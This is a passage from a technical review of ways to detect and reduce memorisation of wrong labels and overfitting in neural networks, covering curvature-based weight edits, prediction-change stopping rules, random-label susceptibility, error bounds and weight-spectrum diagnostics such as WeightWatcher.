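The edit made the network forget nearly all the wrong labels and predict most of the true ones, without retraining. It did not undo all the damage, since the same network trained without added noise reached 77.2%. The cruder method removed just as much memorisation, so the advantage of using curvature is that it spares the useful directions.

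In a language model, memorisation means reciting training text. Merullo and colleagues gave OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion weights, the openings of passages that it could complete word for word. Deleting low-curvature directions in three layers cut exact recitation from 99.9% to 3.4% on passages from the training data, and to 16.1% on famous historical quotations, which they had not used to tune the edit. A competing method that learns from examples of what to forget left recitation of the quotations at 60%. Deleting the directions also raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text, which measures how poorly it predicts the next word, from 19.0 to 22.8.

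The edited model also got worse at some tasks other than recitation. It kept 95 to 106% of its original scores on logical reasoning, but only 74 to 86% on recalling facts without a source and 66 to 74% on arithmetic. On one word problem, it wrote out the same steps as before, with flocks of 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but added them up to 220 instead of 260. Its recall of facts fell most for the rarest kinds, such as who runs a given company.

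This pattern fits the averaging argument, which depends only on how many examples use a direction. Rare facts and wrong labels can both sit in weak directions, so a curvature signal built on those directions would not distinguish memorising errors from learning rare but correct things. Merullo and colleagues say that they can't tell whether the arithmetic loss comes from memorised sums or from precise machinery that few inputs use. Choosing which layers to edit also required examples already known to be memorised.

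### Wrong labels spread over the whole spectrum

Bernstein and colleagues repeated the deletion test on a smaller scale with the exact Fisher matrix of each layer. They trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 until it fitted every training label. In one version they added 500 images of random noise with arbitrary labels, and in the other they mislabelled 10% of the real images.

The results for the noise images roughly match what the averaging argument predicts. When Bernstein and colleagues kept only the 45 strongest directions in the first layer, accuracy on real images was close to its maximum, but the network gave fewer than 30% of the noise images the labels it was trained on. Real images contributed most to the strongest directions, while noise images contributed most to the weakest. In the last layer, however, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as they restored directions, so deleting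 weak directions there could not separate the two.

The prediction failed with wrong labels. In the first layer, the ratio between the contributions of wrongly and correctly labelled images was the same from the strongest directions to the weakest. A likely reason is that the Fisher matrix depends on the image and the network's predictions, but not on the given label. A picture of a cat labelled "truck" activates most of the same features as other pictures of cats.

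Deleting weak directions still helped in some layers, but the result depended on the images used to compute the Fisher matrix. In a convolutional layer near the end of the network, a matrix computed from correctly labelled images separated the true pattern from the memorised labels. A matrix computed from a sample of the full training set, including wrongly labelled images, separated them less well, and across the whole network the separation broke down. A trainer who doesn't know which labels are wrong can't pick out the correctly labelled images. Held-out images without labels might work instead, since the matrix needs no labels, but Bernstein and colleagues didn't try them.

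They also removed the directions that mattered most to a single image, one image at a time. After they deleted the top nine for a wrongly labelled image, the network still gave the other wrongly labelled images their assigned labels 99.8% of the time, and test accuracy fell only from 73.4% to 72.4%. The targeted images switched to their true labels more often than they kept the false ones. Each wrong label therefore seemed to be stored separately, even though the wrongly labelled images were spread over the whole spectrum. Deleting nine directions for one noise image, however, cut accuracy on all the noise images from 100% to 75.6%, so the noise images shared storage at the weak end of the spectrum.

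To explain why deletion can help or hurt, Bernstein and colleagues worked out a linear model. Each example has r informative features and d random "barcode" features, which distinguish it from other examples but carry no information about the label. With n examples, the model fits part of the label noise through accidental matches between barcodes and errors. Deleting the barcode weights after training lowers the expected squared error on new, correctly labelled data by

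v × d / (n − r − d − 1),

where v is the variance of the label noise. With one informative feature, labels of 1 or −1 and 10% of them flipped, v is 0.36. For 500 barcode features, the gain is 0.36 with 1,002 examples and 0.019 with 10,002. At the same noise rate, memorisation does far less damage when data are plentiful.

This formula assumes that the trainer can tell the two kinds of feature apart. Barcode features have a variance of 1, and an informative feature stands out from them only if its variance exceeds 1 + √(d/(n − r)), which is about 1.7 in the smaller example. Below that threshold, the weak directions mix real information with memorised noise, so deleting them removes both. In that case, the model does best with nothing deleted when few labels are wrong, and with only some of the weak directions deleted when more are wrong.

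## Stopping without a validation set: tests based on predictions

Curvature is worth measuring only if it works better than signals that need much less computation. Recording the class that a network predicts for each training image takes almost no extra computation, whereas measuring input curvature made each training batch about ten times slower. Memorisation is also, by definition, a change in predictions. Signals based on predictions can still fail, however, and the complexity peak came far too late on MNIST when most labels were wrong. A more successful rule counts the predictions that change from one epoch to the next.

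### Counting changed predictions

Yuan and colleagues call their rule Label Wave. It works like this:

1. After each epoch, record the class that the network predicts for every training example.
2. Count the examples whose predicted class has changed since the previous epoch.
3. Average this count over the last k epochs.
4. Save the network whenever the average reaches a new low.
5. Stop when the patience runs out without a new low, and return the last saved network.

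Suppose the counts for epochs 1 to 5 are 900, 520, 310, 360 and 480, with no averaging (k = 1) and a patience of two. The rule saves the network after epochs 1, 2 and 3, stops after epoch 5, and returns the network from epoch 3. With k = 2, the averages for epochs 2 to 5 are 710, 415, 335 and 420, so the rule returns the network from epoch 4. Averaging removes chance dips but delays the response. Yuan and colleagues found a correlation between the averaged count and test accuracy of −0.86 without averaging, −0.96 for k = 3 and −0.94 for k = 10.

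The rule uses no held-out data and no labels, not even the given ones. It needs at most one extra round of predictions on the training set per epoch.

When Yuan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, the count at first fell along with the test error while the network learned simple patterns. It began to rise at about the epoch with the lowest test error, when the network started to fit wrong labels in earnest. Later it fell again and levelled off as the network settled on the given labels. The rule therefore has to take the first minimum, because the lowest count of the whole run may come at the end, when memorisation is complete.

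The rise in the middle stage also involves correctly labelled images. Yuan and colleagues counted how many of these the network had classified correctly in all of the last eight epochs. After the best epoch, more than half had been misclassified at least once in that window. Fitting wrong labels evidently disturbs the predictions for many other images, which makes the change easier to see.

In the main tests, the network that Label Wave chose was at most 0.93 percentage points less accurate than the best network saved at any epoch. These tests covered symmetric noise from 10% to 80%, image-dependent noise, human labels, and seven network designs. For two settings the paper lists the chosen network as more accurate than the best one (80.6% against 80.2% in one case). That is impossible within a single set of runs, so some of the reported gaps can't be exact.

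Yuan and colleagues then compared Label Wave with the usual method of holding out part of the training set. The table shows test accuracy with 40% symmetric noise, averaged over five runs.

| Share of images held out | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 77.4% | 43.7% |
| 20% | 78.9% | 46.0% |
| 10% | 79.9% | 48.4% |
| 5% | 80.3% | 49.7% |
| None, Label Wave | 81.6% | 51.0% |
| None, best network at any epoch | 81.8% | 51.1% |

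Label Wave beat stopping with a 5% validation set by 1.3 points on both datasets. Part of that gain comes from training on 2,500 more images, and part seems to come from choosing a better epoch. When Yuan and colleagues computed both signals on the same subset of images, the prediction changes ranked the saved networks more accurately than the validation error did. The table doesn't include a stronger baseline, which would use the validation set only to find the best epoch and then retrain on all the images for that many epochs. This would take a second training run.

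Label Wave's advantage over a validation set shrinks when the training method already resists wrong labels. With the regularisation method that Sheng Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020, stopping with Label Wave gave 90.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 90.2% for stopping with a 5% validation set.

In an appendix, Yuan and colleagues say that Label Wave does not apply when few or no labels are wrong. The rule detects the middle stage, which clean data or strong regularisation can remove, and they add that early stopping may not be necessary in those cases. This is of little help to someone who doesn't know how noisy the labels are, because any bump in the curve that lasts longer than the patience still ends the run. The rule worked at 10% noise, where the gap to the best network was about half a point or less.

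The count probably also depends on the learning rate, because smaller steps change fewer predictions. Yuan and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed in their basic set-up. Lowering it steadily during training, as is common, would tend to reduce the count, which could hide or delay the rise that marks the stopping point.

Baygorrea and Gomes tested the rule independently and found that Label Wave beat the complexity peak. But they tested only one kind of small network, and they added the comparison after they had set their hypotheses.

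### How easily a network fits random labels

A more direct test for memorisation is to give the network labels that contain no information and see how easily it learns them. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization*, Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran (2022) trained one copy of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, on clean CIFAR-10 labels and another with half the labels randomised. The first reached 95.4% test accuracy and the second 58.4%. The researchers then trained each copy further on a single picture of a deer labelled "cat". The copy trained on noisy labels predicted "cat" after 2 steps, and the one trained on clean labels after 99. When the new picture had the correct label, the copy trained on clean labels learned it faster.

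To turn this into a measure that is cheap enough to use during training, they defined susceptibility:

1. Take one batch of inputs, from unlabelled data or from the training set, and give them random labels.
2. After each epoch, copy the network and compute the copy's loss on this batch.
3. Update the copy once on the batch, and record how much the loss drops.
4. Discard the copy, carry on training the original, and average the drops over all epochs so far.

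If the drops in the first three epochs are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, the susceptibility after the third is 0.2. The drops are averaged because the learning rate often shrinks to almost nothing late in training, which makes a single drop uninformative. But averaging also slows the response. If the drop is 0.1 for 20 epochs and then jumps to 0.3, the susceptibility five epochs later is only 0.14.

With 50,000 images in batches of 128, an epoch has 391 updates, so the extra update adds well under 1% to the training time. The method needs no held-out data, because the batch can come from the training set.

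Forouzesh and colleagues support the idea with a theorem about very wide two-layer networks with squared-error loss. Such a network fits some patterns of labels quickly and others slowly, at rates that depend only on the inputs. True labels lie mostly along the fast patterns, while random labels are spread over all of them. A network trained on true labels has therefore fitted more by the time the labels are replaced with random ones, so it has more to undo. In their calculations for 1,000 MNIST images, the loss after a given number of steps on the random labels was higher when the original labels were cleaner.

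The theorem supports counting steps, as in the deer test, but not measuring the one-step drop. Every network in this model learns at the same rates, so the one with the higher loss also has the larger first drop. Suppose each step reduces the error along some pattern by 1%, and therefore its square by about 2%. A squared error of 1.4 then falls by 0.028, and one of 1.0 falls by 0.020. The network trained on clean labels would therefore look more susceptible. Real networks show the opposite, so the support for susceptibility comes from the experiments.

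Forouzesh and colleagues trained many network designs on CIFAR-10 after redrawing half the labels at random. Susceptibility correlated at 0.88 with the share of wrong labels the networks had memorised.

A network that gives the same answer to every input also has low susceptibility to random labels, so low susceptibility is not enough to identify a good network. Forouzesh and colleagues therefore combine susceptibility with training accuracy, measured against the given labels. They split the networks into four groups at the average of each quantity. The table shows the average test accuracy of each group. The labels in Clothing-1M come from the text that accompanied the pictures, and those in Animal-10N come from search engines.

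| Training accuracy | Susceptibility | CIFAR-10, half the labels redrawn | Clothing-1M | Animal-10N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 76.0% | 61.8% | 96.4% |
| High | High | 70.6% | 57.9% | 92.5% |
| Low | Low | 52.5% | 51.3% | 91.2% |
| Low | High | 58.2% | 51.4% | 89.4% |

Networks chosen with full knowledge of which labels were wrong averaged 77.9% on CIFAR-10, only about two points more than the best group. On MNIST with the same kind of noise, higher training accuracy went with lower test accuracy across all the networks (a correlation of −0.77). After Forouzesh and colleagues removed the more susceptible half, the correlation between training and test accuracy was 0.86.

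They also compared their method with accuracy on a noisy validation set. The table shows how well each measure correlates with test accuracy on CIFAR-10, using Kendall's rank correlation. The set size is the number of validation examples for validation accuracy and the number of randomly labelled examples for their method.

| Size of the set | Noisy validation accuracy | Susceptibility and training accuracy |
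|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.79 |
| 128 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| 512 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 2,048 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 8,192 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| 10,000 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

Noisy validation does as well with a few thousand examples and slightly better with more. The comparison is not quite fair, because Forouzesh and colleagues discarded the more susceptible half of the networks before computing the last column, so the method isn't penalised for any good networks it discarded. It did keep the most accurate network.

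The group averages also make sense only for a collection of networks. Someone training a single network has to look for a sharp rise in susceptibility instead. In one ResNet, this rise coincided with the memorisation of wrong labels. In an EfficientNet, another image classifier, neither susceptibility nor the memorised fraction gave a reason to stop before the end of training.

At 10% noise, Forouzesh and colleagues found some networks that had memorised every wrong label and still had high test accuracy, while others had memorised less but were no more accurate. A gauge of memorisation would reject good networks in such cases. Susceptibility also doesn't indicate how easily small changes to the input can fool a network. Among networks trained with half the labels redrawn, neither susceptibility nor the memorised fraction was related to the success rate of such an attack. This is some evidence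 that memorisation isn't the main cause of vulnerability to these attacks in practice, but the networks differed in design, which could have masked an effect.

Two other signals did worse at tracking memorisation. In 2019 Jie Zhang and colleagues proposed replacing some labels at random, retraining, and measuring how far training accuracy falls, reasoning that a good network should not fit the new labels. When the original labels were already noisy, the size of this fall did not identify the networks that had memorised less. In 2022 Lu and He proposed splitting the training losses into a low group and a high group and tracking the distance between their averages. Forouzesh and colleagues accept that this may work as a stopping rule for one network, but found it misleading for comparing different networks.

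### An error bound from random labels

Random labels can also give a guarantee about error on new data. *RATT* (2021) describes how to mix randomly labelled examples into the training set, train as usual, and compare the network's errors on the two kinds of example. This takes additional unlabelled inputs but no held-out labels. The bound for two classes is

error on new data ≤ error on the original examples + 1 − 2 × (error on the random labels),

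plus an allowance for chance that shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of randomly labelled examples.

With two classes, about half of the random labels are wrong. A network can't fit wrong labels better on new examples than on its training examples, so if its error on the wrong training labels is high, its error on new wrong labels is at least as high. Because there are only two classes, any prediction that differs from a wrong label is correct, so a network that does not fit the wrong training labels must be accurate on new data.

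The table shows how the bound might change during training, leaving out the allowance for chance.

| Stage of training | Error on original labels | Error on random labels | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still learning the pattern | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Pattern learned, little memorised | 4% | 48% | 8% |
| Many random labels fitted | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| All random labels fitted | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The bound could therefore serve as a stopping signal, and one would choose the epoch where it is lowest. It becomes useless once the network has fitted the random labels. It must also allow for chance, because with 4,000 random labels the measured error on them typically varies by 0.8 points, and the bound doubles this variation to 1.6 points.

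The proof covers only methods that find the lowest possible training error, so for deep networks the guarantee depends on the assumption that the trained network fits the wrong labels in its training set at least as well as wrong labels on new examples. This is very likely to be true, but nobody can check it without held-out labels. When *RATT* tested the bound on BERT, a language model trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, the guaranteed accuracy was 79.8% and the test accuracy was 88.0%.

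With more classes, the bound is more sensitive to small changes in the error on the random labels. For c classes, the last part becomes c − 1 − c × (error on the random labels). With ten classes, a network that has memorised nothing gets 90% of the random labels wrong. If that error falls to 88%, the bound rises by 20 percentage points.

If the original labels are noisy, the bound applies to the error measured against equally noisy labels. With two classes and 30% of the labels wrong, a network that has learned the pattern perfectly and memorised nothing has an error of 30% on the original labels and 50% on the random ones. The bound is then 30%, which by Toner and Storkey's formula corresponds to a true error of zero. If the network then memorises a tenth of the wrong labels in each set, the errors fall to 27% and 45% and the bound rises to 37%, which corresponds to a true error of at most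 17.5%. Converting the bound to a true error requires knowing the noise rate.

The cat-and-dog networks of Boncoraglio and Zdeborová are a difficult case for this bound. The version with random labels on actual cats and dogs is almost exactly the design that *RATT* describes. The larger, deeper networks did best at a point where the bound would have been 100%.

### Held-out examples with the same noise

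Toner and Storkey argue that these tests are unnecessary when data are plentiful, because a validation set with the same label noise as the training set is good enough for deciding when to stop. Their method only requires holding out some examples, and nobody has to check the labels.

They need the noise to preserve the classes, meaning that for every kind of input, the most common noisy label is the same as the most common true one. For example, wolves may be mislabelled as dogs, but not so often that "dog" becomes the more common label for them. Symmetric noise meets this condition up to a noise rate of (c − 1)/c for c classes, which is 90% for ten. In their tests on Fashion-MNIST with symmetric noise and on MNIST with uneven noise, stopping on noisy labels did about as well as stopping on clean ones until the noise rate crossed the limit, which was 33% for the uneven noise on MNIST. Beyond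 the limit, the results of the two methods diverged at once.

But preserving the classes isn't enough to guarantee that the network with the lowest noisy error also has the lowest true error. Toner and Storkey prove that only symmetric noise at the same rate for every input guarantees this. With other noise it can fail, for example when half the animals are wolves and half are dogs, all the dogs have the right label, and 40% of the wolves are labelled "dog".

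| Network | Wolves it calls dogs | Dogs it calls wolves | True error | Error on noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 0% | 10% | 22% |
| Second | 0% | 10% | 5% | 25% |
| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |

The first network would have a lower error than the second on a noisy validation set, although it makes twice as many mistakes, because its mistakes match the direction of the noise. If one of the candidates is a perfect network, it will have the lowest noisy error, as Toner and Storkey prove for all noise that preserves the classes. This would no longer hold if 60% of the wolves were labelled "dog". A network that called every animal a dog would then have a noisy error of 20%, against 30% for the perfect network.

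The decision trees that went wrong under pair-flip noise are a real example of this. A neural network trained on the same data did much better, and its noisy and clean validation accuracies peaked almost together. Toner and Storkey leave out images that belong to none of the classes, such as Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's automobiles.

The headline result, that stopping on noisy labels matched stopping on clean labels in 93% of settings, depends on a generous test. Each method was run three times, and the two count as matching if the ranges of one standard deviation around their average accuracies overlap. In one setting, stopping on noisy labels gave an average accuracy of 53.9% and stopping on clean labels gave 75.1%, but this counts as a match because accuracy varied so much across the three runs with noisy labels.

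With two classes, 30% noise and a true error of 5%, it takes about 29 noisy labels to estimate the true error as precisely as one clean label does. Comparing two epochs on the same examples takes only about six noisy labels for each clean one. A trainer who checks 500 labels by hand can therefore compare epochs about as well as one who uses 3,000 unchecked labels.

In Baygorrea and Gomes's MNIST runs with symmetric noise, stopping on noisy held-out labels lost little accuracy at noise rates up to 60%, which supports Toner and Storkey for this type of noise.

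### When stopping early is a mistake

Even a good stopping signal is no use if the network would have kept improving with more training. Toner and Storkey also trained networks for the full 100 to 150 epochs, and the table shows test accuracy for some of their settings. The corrected loss adjusts the network's predictions for the known pattern of label noise.

| Data and loss function | Stopped on noisy labels | Stopped on clean labels | Trained to the end |
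|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, symmetric noise, cross-entropy | 88.4% | 88.3% | 34.2% |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric noise, cross-entropy | 59.5% | 63.7% | 37.2% |
| CIFAR-10, uneven noise, cross-entropy | 83.6% | 83.6% | 84.5% |
| CIFAR-10, uneven noise, corrected loss | 84.6% | 85.4% | 89.6% |

Under symmetric noise, stopping early prevented accuracy from collapsing. On CIFAR-10 with uneven noise, training to the end gave better results with all six loss functions. It also beat stopping based on clean validation labels, so label noise in the validation set was not the cause. The likely cause is the patience of ten epochs, which ends a run when accuracy dips for longer than that, even if it would have recovered later. Toner and Storkey recommend a larger patience when the noise rate is low, because of epoch-wise double descent.

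Boncoraglio and Zdeborová propose that large, deep image classifiers with competitive accuracy do not benefit from early stopping, even when many labels are wrong. Their evidence comes from networks trained with squared-error loss and a constant learning rate, without image augmentation or weight decay. Theories of shallow networks, including Montanari and Urbani's, reach the opposite conclusion. The collapse on MNIST and CIFAR-10 doesn't refute the proposal, because the networks there were far from the best accuracy possible on those datasets.

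Someone with enough compute for a full run doesn't have to decide when to stop. They can save the network at every epoch and use noisy held-out labels to choose among all the saved networks, including the last. Label Wave can't be used this way, because its count of changed predictions can fall again at the end of training whether the last network is good or bad.

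## Detecting overfitting from the weights alone

Someone who downloads an open-weight model usually gets its final weights, which are large tables of numbers, and a short description, but not the training data, held-out loss or earlier versions. None of the signals discussed so far can be measured from these alone. Measuring sharpness requires the training set, measuring input curvature requires images, and the gauges based on random labels require inputs and a training run to monitor.

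Charles Martin's open-source program WeightWatcher checks those tables for signs of trouble. Hari Prakash and Martin have used it to detect a kind of overfitting that sets in after extremely long training. Their experiments use only correct labels, so they concern overfitting but not the memorisation of wrong labels.

### A network that learns the pattern and then loses it

Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on 1,000 MNIST digits, 100 of each, using squared-error loss. They multiplied the usual starting weights by eight to encourage grokking, and trained without weight decay for 10 million updates of 200 images each, or two million passes through the training set.

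Training accuracy approached 100% within 100,000 updates while test accuracy was still low. Test accuracy then climbed to a peak at about one million updates. By 10 million updates, it had fallen to about 50%, although the network still classified nearly all its training images correctly. Prakash and Martin call this late collapse anti-grokking.

Prakash and Martin reproduced the result on two other tasks in *Detecting Overfitting in Neural Networks During Long-Horizon Grokking Using Random Matrix Theory* (2026). A one-layer transformer learned modular addition, and an eight-layer network in the style of GPT-2 learned to combine pairs of made-up facts. Both learned to generalise, then lost much of that ability. The result still lacks independent confirmation. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) also studies grokking, but its runs stop at 50,000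 updates, long before such a loss would occur.

### The eigenvalues of a random matrix

The detection method compares a layer's weights with pure chance. Suppose a matrix W has N rows and M columns of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance σ². The M eigenvalues of WᵀW/N measure how strongly the matrix stretches inputs along different directions. If N is much larger than M, chance differences average out and every eigenvalue is close to σ². Otherwise the eigenvalues spread out, and for large matrices the Marchenko–Pastur law gives the exact shape of their distribution. All of them fall between

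σ²(1 − √(M/N))² and σ²(1 + √(M/N))².

The first layer of the MNIST network connects 784 pixels to 200 units. With σ = 1, its eigenvalues would lie between 0.24 and 2.27 if the weights were random. The Marchenko–Pastur law, which gives this range, holds for many distributions of the individual weights, as long as extremely large values are rare enough. The largest eigenvalue of a big random matrix exceeds the upper limit only slightly, if at all, so an eigenvalue of 5 in this layer would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

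A trained layer nearly always has eigenvalues beyond the edge, because its weights form patterns that reflect what the network has learned. Prakash and Martin therefore remove the patterns first:

1. Take the weight matrix of one layer.
2. Shuffle its entries, so that every weight lands in a random row and column.
3. Compute the eigenvalues and fit the Marchenko–Pastur law to them.
4. Count the eigenvalues that lie beyond the upper edge by more than the expected chance variation.
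5. Repeat with new shuffles and average the counts.

They call the outliers that survive shuffling correlation traps. The procedure needs no data, no labels and no training history.

### Outliers appear with the collapse

The first layer of the MNIST network had no outliers while the network only fitted its training set, none at peak test accuracy, and nine after the collapse. For modular addition, the accuracies in the table are averaged over several checkpoints and the outlier counts over eight weight matrices.

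| Phase | First layer, MNIST: outliers | Modular addition: outliers per matrix | Modular addition: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set fitted, pattern not learned | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| Pattern learned | 0 | 0 | 97% |
| After the collapse | 9 | 4.9 | 68% |

To check that the fitting procedure had not produced the change, Prakash and Martin generated 1,000 random matrices of the same size and processed them the same way. In the first two phases, the MNIST layer's distance from the law was typical of these matrices. After the collapse, it was larger than for any of them. With weight decay, the first layer had two outliers instead of an average of 7.5, and test accuracy fell much less.

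The exact number of outliers is less reliable than their presence. Across runs, the first layer averaged 7.5 outliers, with a standard deviation of 5.6. At one collapsed checkpoint the three layers had about 38 outliers in total, at most ten of them from the output layer, which has only ten eigenvalues. In a more detailed count, the three layers already had 2.3 outliers in total while test accuracy was high, so a single outlier is weak evidence of a collapse.

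The zeros in the first row mean that the method finds nothing unusual at a stage when the network has fitted its training set but does badly on new data. A clean result therefore doesn't show that a downloaded model works on new inputs.

### What survives a shuffle

Shuffling a layer's weights keeps their values but destroys every relation between a weight and its neighbours. The expected number of outliers therefore depends only on those values and the layer's shape. Correlation traps show that a layer's weights have an unusual distribution, but despite their name, they can't show which weights are correlated with each other.

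Outliers can arise if that distribution has a nonzero average, which adds the same number to every entry, or if it produces a few very large weights. Under the usual threshold for a signal to stand out from random noise, a single weight in an N × M matrix must be larger than about (NM)^(1/4) standard deviations, which is about 20 for the first MNIST layer. A shift in the average needs to be only about a twentieth of a standard deviation there, but it creates just one outlier per layer.

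In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), Prakash and Martin blamed a large shift in the average weight, but their later controls rule this out as the main cause. The table shows the total number of outliers in a collapsed MNIST network after different edits to the weights.

| Edit before shuffling | Outliers in all three layers |
|---|---|
| None | 38.2 |
| Subtract each layer's average weight | 36.4 |
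| Adjust the largest weights slightly | 37.6 |
| Set the largest weights to zero | 22.8 |

Prakash and Martin edited as many weights in each layer as they found outliers there. They conclude from the last two rows that the largest weights don't fully explain the outliers. But zeroing about 38 weights in a network with almost 200,000 removed 40% of the outliers, and the next-largest weights may have caused many of the rest. Zeroing the largest weights also lowers the layer's variance, which makes the remaining large weights stand out more. The paper's plots show extreme weights appearing in all three layers after the collapse.

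Prakash and Martin tried a simpler statistic of the same values, kurtosis, which is high when a distribution has extreme values. It tracked the collapse in the language-like task but not in modular addition, and it has no natural cut-off. The Marchenko–Pastur edge does provide one, which helps someone who has a single model and nothing to compare it to.

The overall size of the weights could also be used to detect overfitting. When Prakash and Martin varied the scale of the starting weights, the collapse came earlier or later, but outliers still appeared with it. The length of the whole weight vector averaged 17.5 before the network generalised, 16.8 while it generalised well and 27.6 after the collapse. Length therefore distinguished the collapsed networks too, but a length of 27.6 could not be used to judge a network of another size.

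### Which outliers do harm

A regression model in the 2026 paper shows why an outlier need not be harmful. The model has c adjustable weights for each training example, and its inputs vary more in one direction than in the others, by a factor of 1 + γ. This extra variation becomes visible as an outlier when γ exceeds √c. If the target depends on that direction, the extra variation raises the error on new data only when γ is below c(c − 2). With c = 4, an outlier is visible above γ = 2 and harmful up to γ = 8, and beyond 8 it lowers the error. The model is only an analogy because it concerns patterns in the data and not shuffled weights, but it shows that a larger outlier can be less harmful.

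To rank the outliers of a real network, Prakash and Martin record how they shuffled the weights. They remove one outlier from the shuffled matrix, undo the shuffle, and run the network on random inputs before and after the edit. The outlier's score is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of output probabilities, which is zero when the outputs are identical and at most log 2, or 0.69. If the edit changes a two-class prediction from 90% and 10% to an even split, the divergence is 0.10.

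The rank correlation between the score and the change in test error after removing each outlier was 0.85 for the MNIST network, 0.90 for modular addition and 0.71 for the GPT-2-style network. The random inputs for the MNIST network had the same mean and variance as real MNIST images, and someone with only the weights wouldn't know those values.

The score measures how influential an outlier is, but determining whether its removal would lower or raise the test error requires labelled data. Prakash and Martin found outliers of both kinds, as well as some whose removal made no noticeable difference.

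The most direct evidence that outliers are harmful comes from removing them during further training. A collapsed MNIST network with 50.3% test accuracy was trained for 3,000 more epochs in three ways.

| Treatment | Final test accuracy | Training accuracy | Outliers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 50.8% | 99.2% | 37.8 |
| Editing the largest weights | 58.9% | 98.0% | 10.6 |
| Removing the outliers | 64.5% | 100% | 2.2 |

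Removing the outliers beat ordinary training by 13.7 points. Editing the largest weights gained 8.2 of those points, which again suggests that extreme weights are a large part of the problem. The recovery was only partial, since similar networks averaged about 89% during their good phase. The treatment also requires the training data, and someone who has both the data and saved checkpoints would do better to go back to an earlier checkpoint.

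### The power-law exponent

WeightWatcher's better-known score, α, uses the weights in their original order. In many trained layers, the number of eigenvalues near λ falls off roughly as λ^(−α) for large λ, so doubling λ makes eigenvalues four times rarer when α = 2 and sixteen times rarer when α = 4. According to the theory behind the program, layers are best at α = 2, overfitted below that, and undertrained above about 6.

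The 2025 paper relied mainly on this exponent. Averaged over two layers of the MNIST network, it fell from 4.0 to 2.9 at peak accuracy, still well above the supposed ideal of 2, and to 1.1 after the collapse. In modular addition, outliers made the exponent rise after the collapse, to 3.1 in one layer. Prakash and Martin have since treated the exponent as a secondary signal. They also found that other measures from the grokking literature, such as the share of inactive units, didn't clearly mark the collapse.

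The exponent has done poorly in independent tests. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2025), in *Data Free Metrics Are Not Reparameterisation Invariant*, trained 100 networks on MNIST and replaced one layer at a time. Restoring a layer's initial weights barely affected accuracy, except in the first layer, while drawing new random weights cut accuracy to roughly chance in every layer. The exponent did not distinguish the harmless replacements from the harmful ones, and its average correlation with accuracy was −0.05. Some untrained layers even had exponents in the "good" range between 2 and 6.

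This is a harsh test, because the two kinds of replacement are random draws from the same distribution. No score computed from one layer in isolation could separate them. The same limit applies to the shuffled outliers, because whether a layer works depends on how it fits the layers around it. The study did not test the outliers.

Hu, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias*, found that differences in matrix size and proportions bias estimates of how heavy a layer's tail is. A fixed cut-off of 2 is hard to defend if the estimate shifts with the ratio of rows to columns.

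In *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*, Preen and Smith (2026) used WeightWatcher to try to predict how easily an attacker could tell which examples a network was trained on. They tested 44 fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 44 trained on a set of numerical tables. The exponent had a correlation of −0.08 with the attack's overall success on CIFAR-10 and 0.61 on the tables. Stable rank, which measures how many directions a weight matrix uses, did much better on CIFAR-10, at 0.87, and about the same on the tables, at 0.60. But networks with a higher stable rank also had higher test accuracy, and Preen and Smith suspect that stable rank mostly reflects the size of the network.

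### Wrong labels in the weights

Two studies added wrong labels to the training data and looked for signs of them in the weights. Loftus (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality*, trained fully connected networks on MNIST at 21 noise levels, with between 0 and 100% of the labels redrawn at random. The tail exponent of one middle layer predicted test accuracy at each noise level, based on a fit to the other levels, with an R² of 0.984, where 1 is perfect. The best measure based on the size of the weights reached 0.149.

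Loftus then trained 180 kinds of network on correct labels, varying width, depth, learning rate and weight decay. The exponent's R² fell to 0.167, slightly below the R² for the length of the weight vector. An unusual exponent in a single downloaded network could therefore come from wrong labels or an unusual learning rate. To estimate a noise rate, Loftus first calibrates on networks trained with at least three known noise rates, which requires data and training runs.

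The effect also runs in the opposite direction from the one WeightWatcher's cut-off assumes. In the first layer, the exponent was 2.1 after training on true labels and 3.5 after training on shuffled ones. Loftus estimates it differently from WeightWatcher, so the values aren't directly comparable, but a rule that flags low exponents would have picked out the network trained on true labels.

The difference was clearer in that layer's unshuffled weights, where 6.4% of the eigenvalues lay beyond the Marchenko–Pastur edge with true labels and 76% with shuffled labels. Loftus attributes the gap to the number of patterns the layer has to store, about one per class for true labels and up to one per example for random ones. But entirely random labels are an extreme case, and the gap was narrower in the last convolutional layer of another network, 49% against 84%.

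In *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2022) found much subtler traces at a lower noise rate. They tested whether the directions in a layer's weight matrix looked random. Shuffling 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels barely changed the result for the strongest directions, which hold the true pattern. They also deleted directions one after another and found that the network stored the wrong labels mainly in directions of intermediate strength.

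With 40% of the labels shuffled, deleting the weak and intermediate directions raised test accuracy by up to 2.5%. Also shrinking the strongest directions, which the random part of the weights inflates, increased the gain to as much as 6%. The researchers used 2,000 held-out images to choose how much to remove, so the method still needs some data. It also gave no gain in the networks that most needed repair, those trained far beyond the point of fitting every label, where the researchers believe the pattern and the noise had mixed.

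### A weights-only score for stopping

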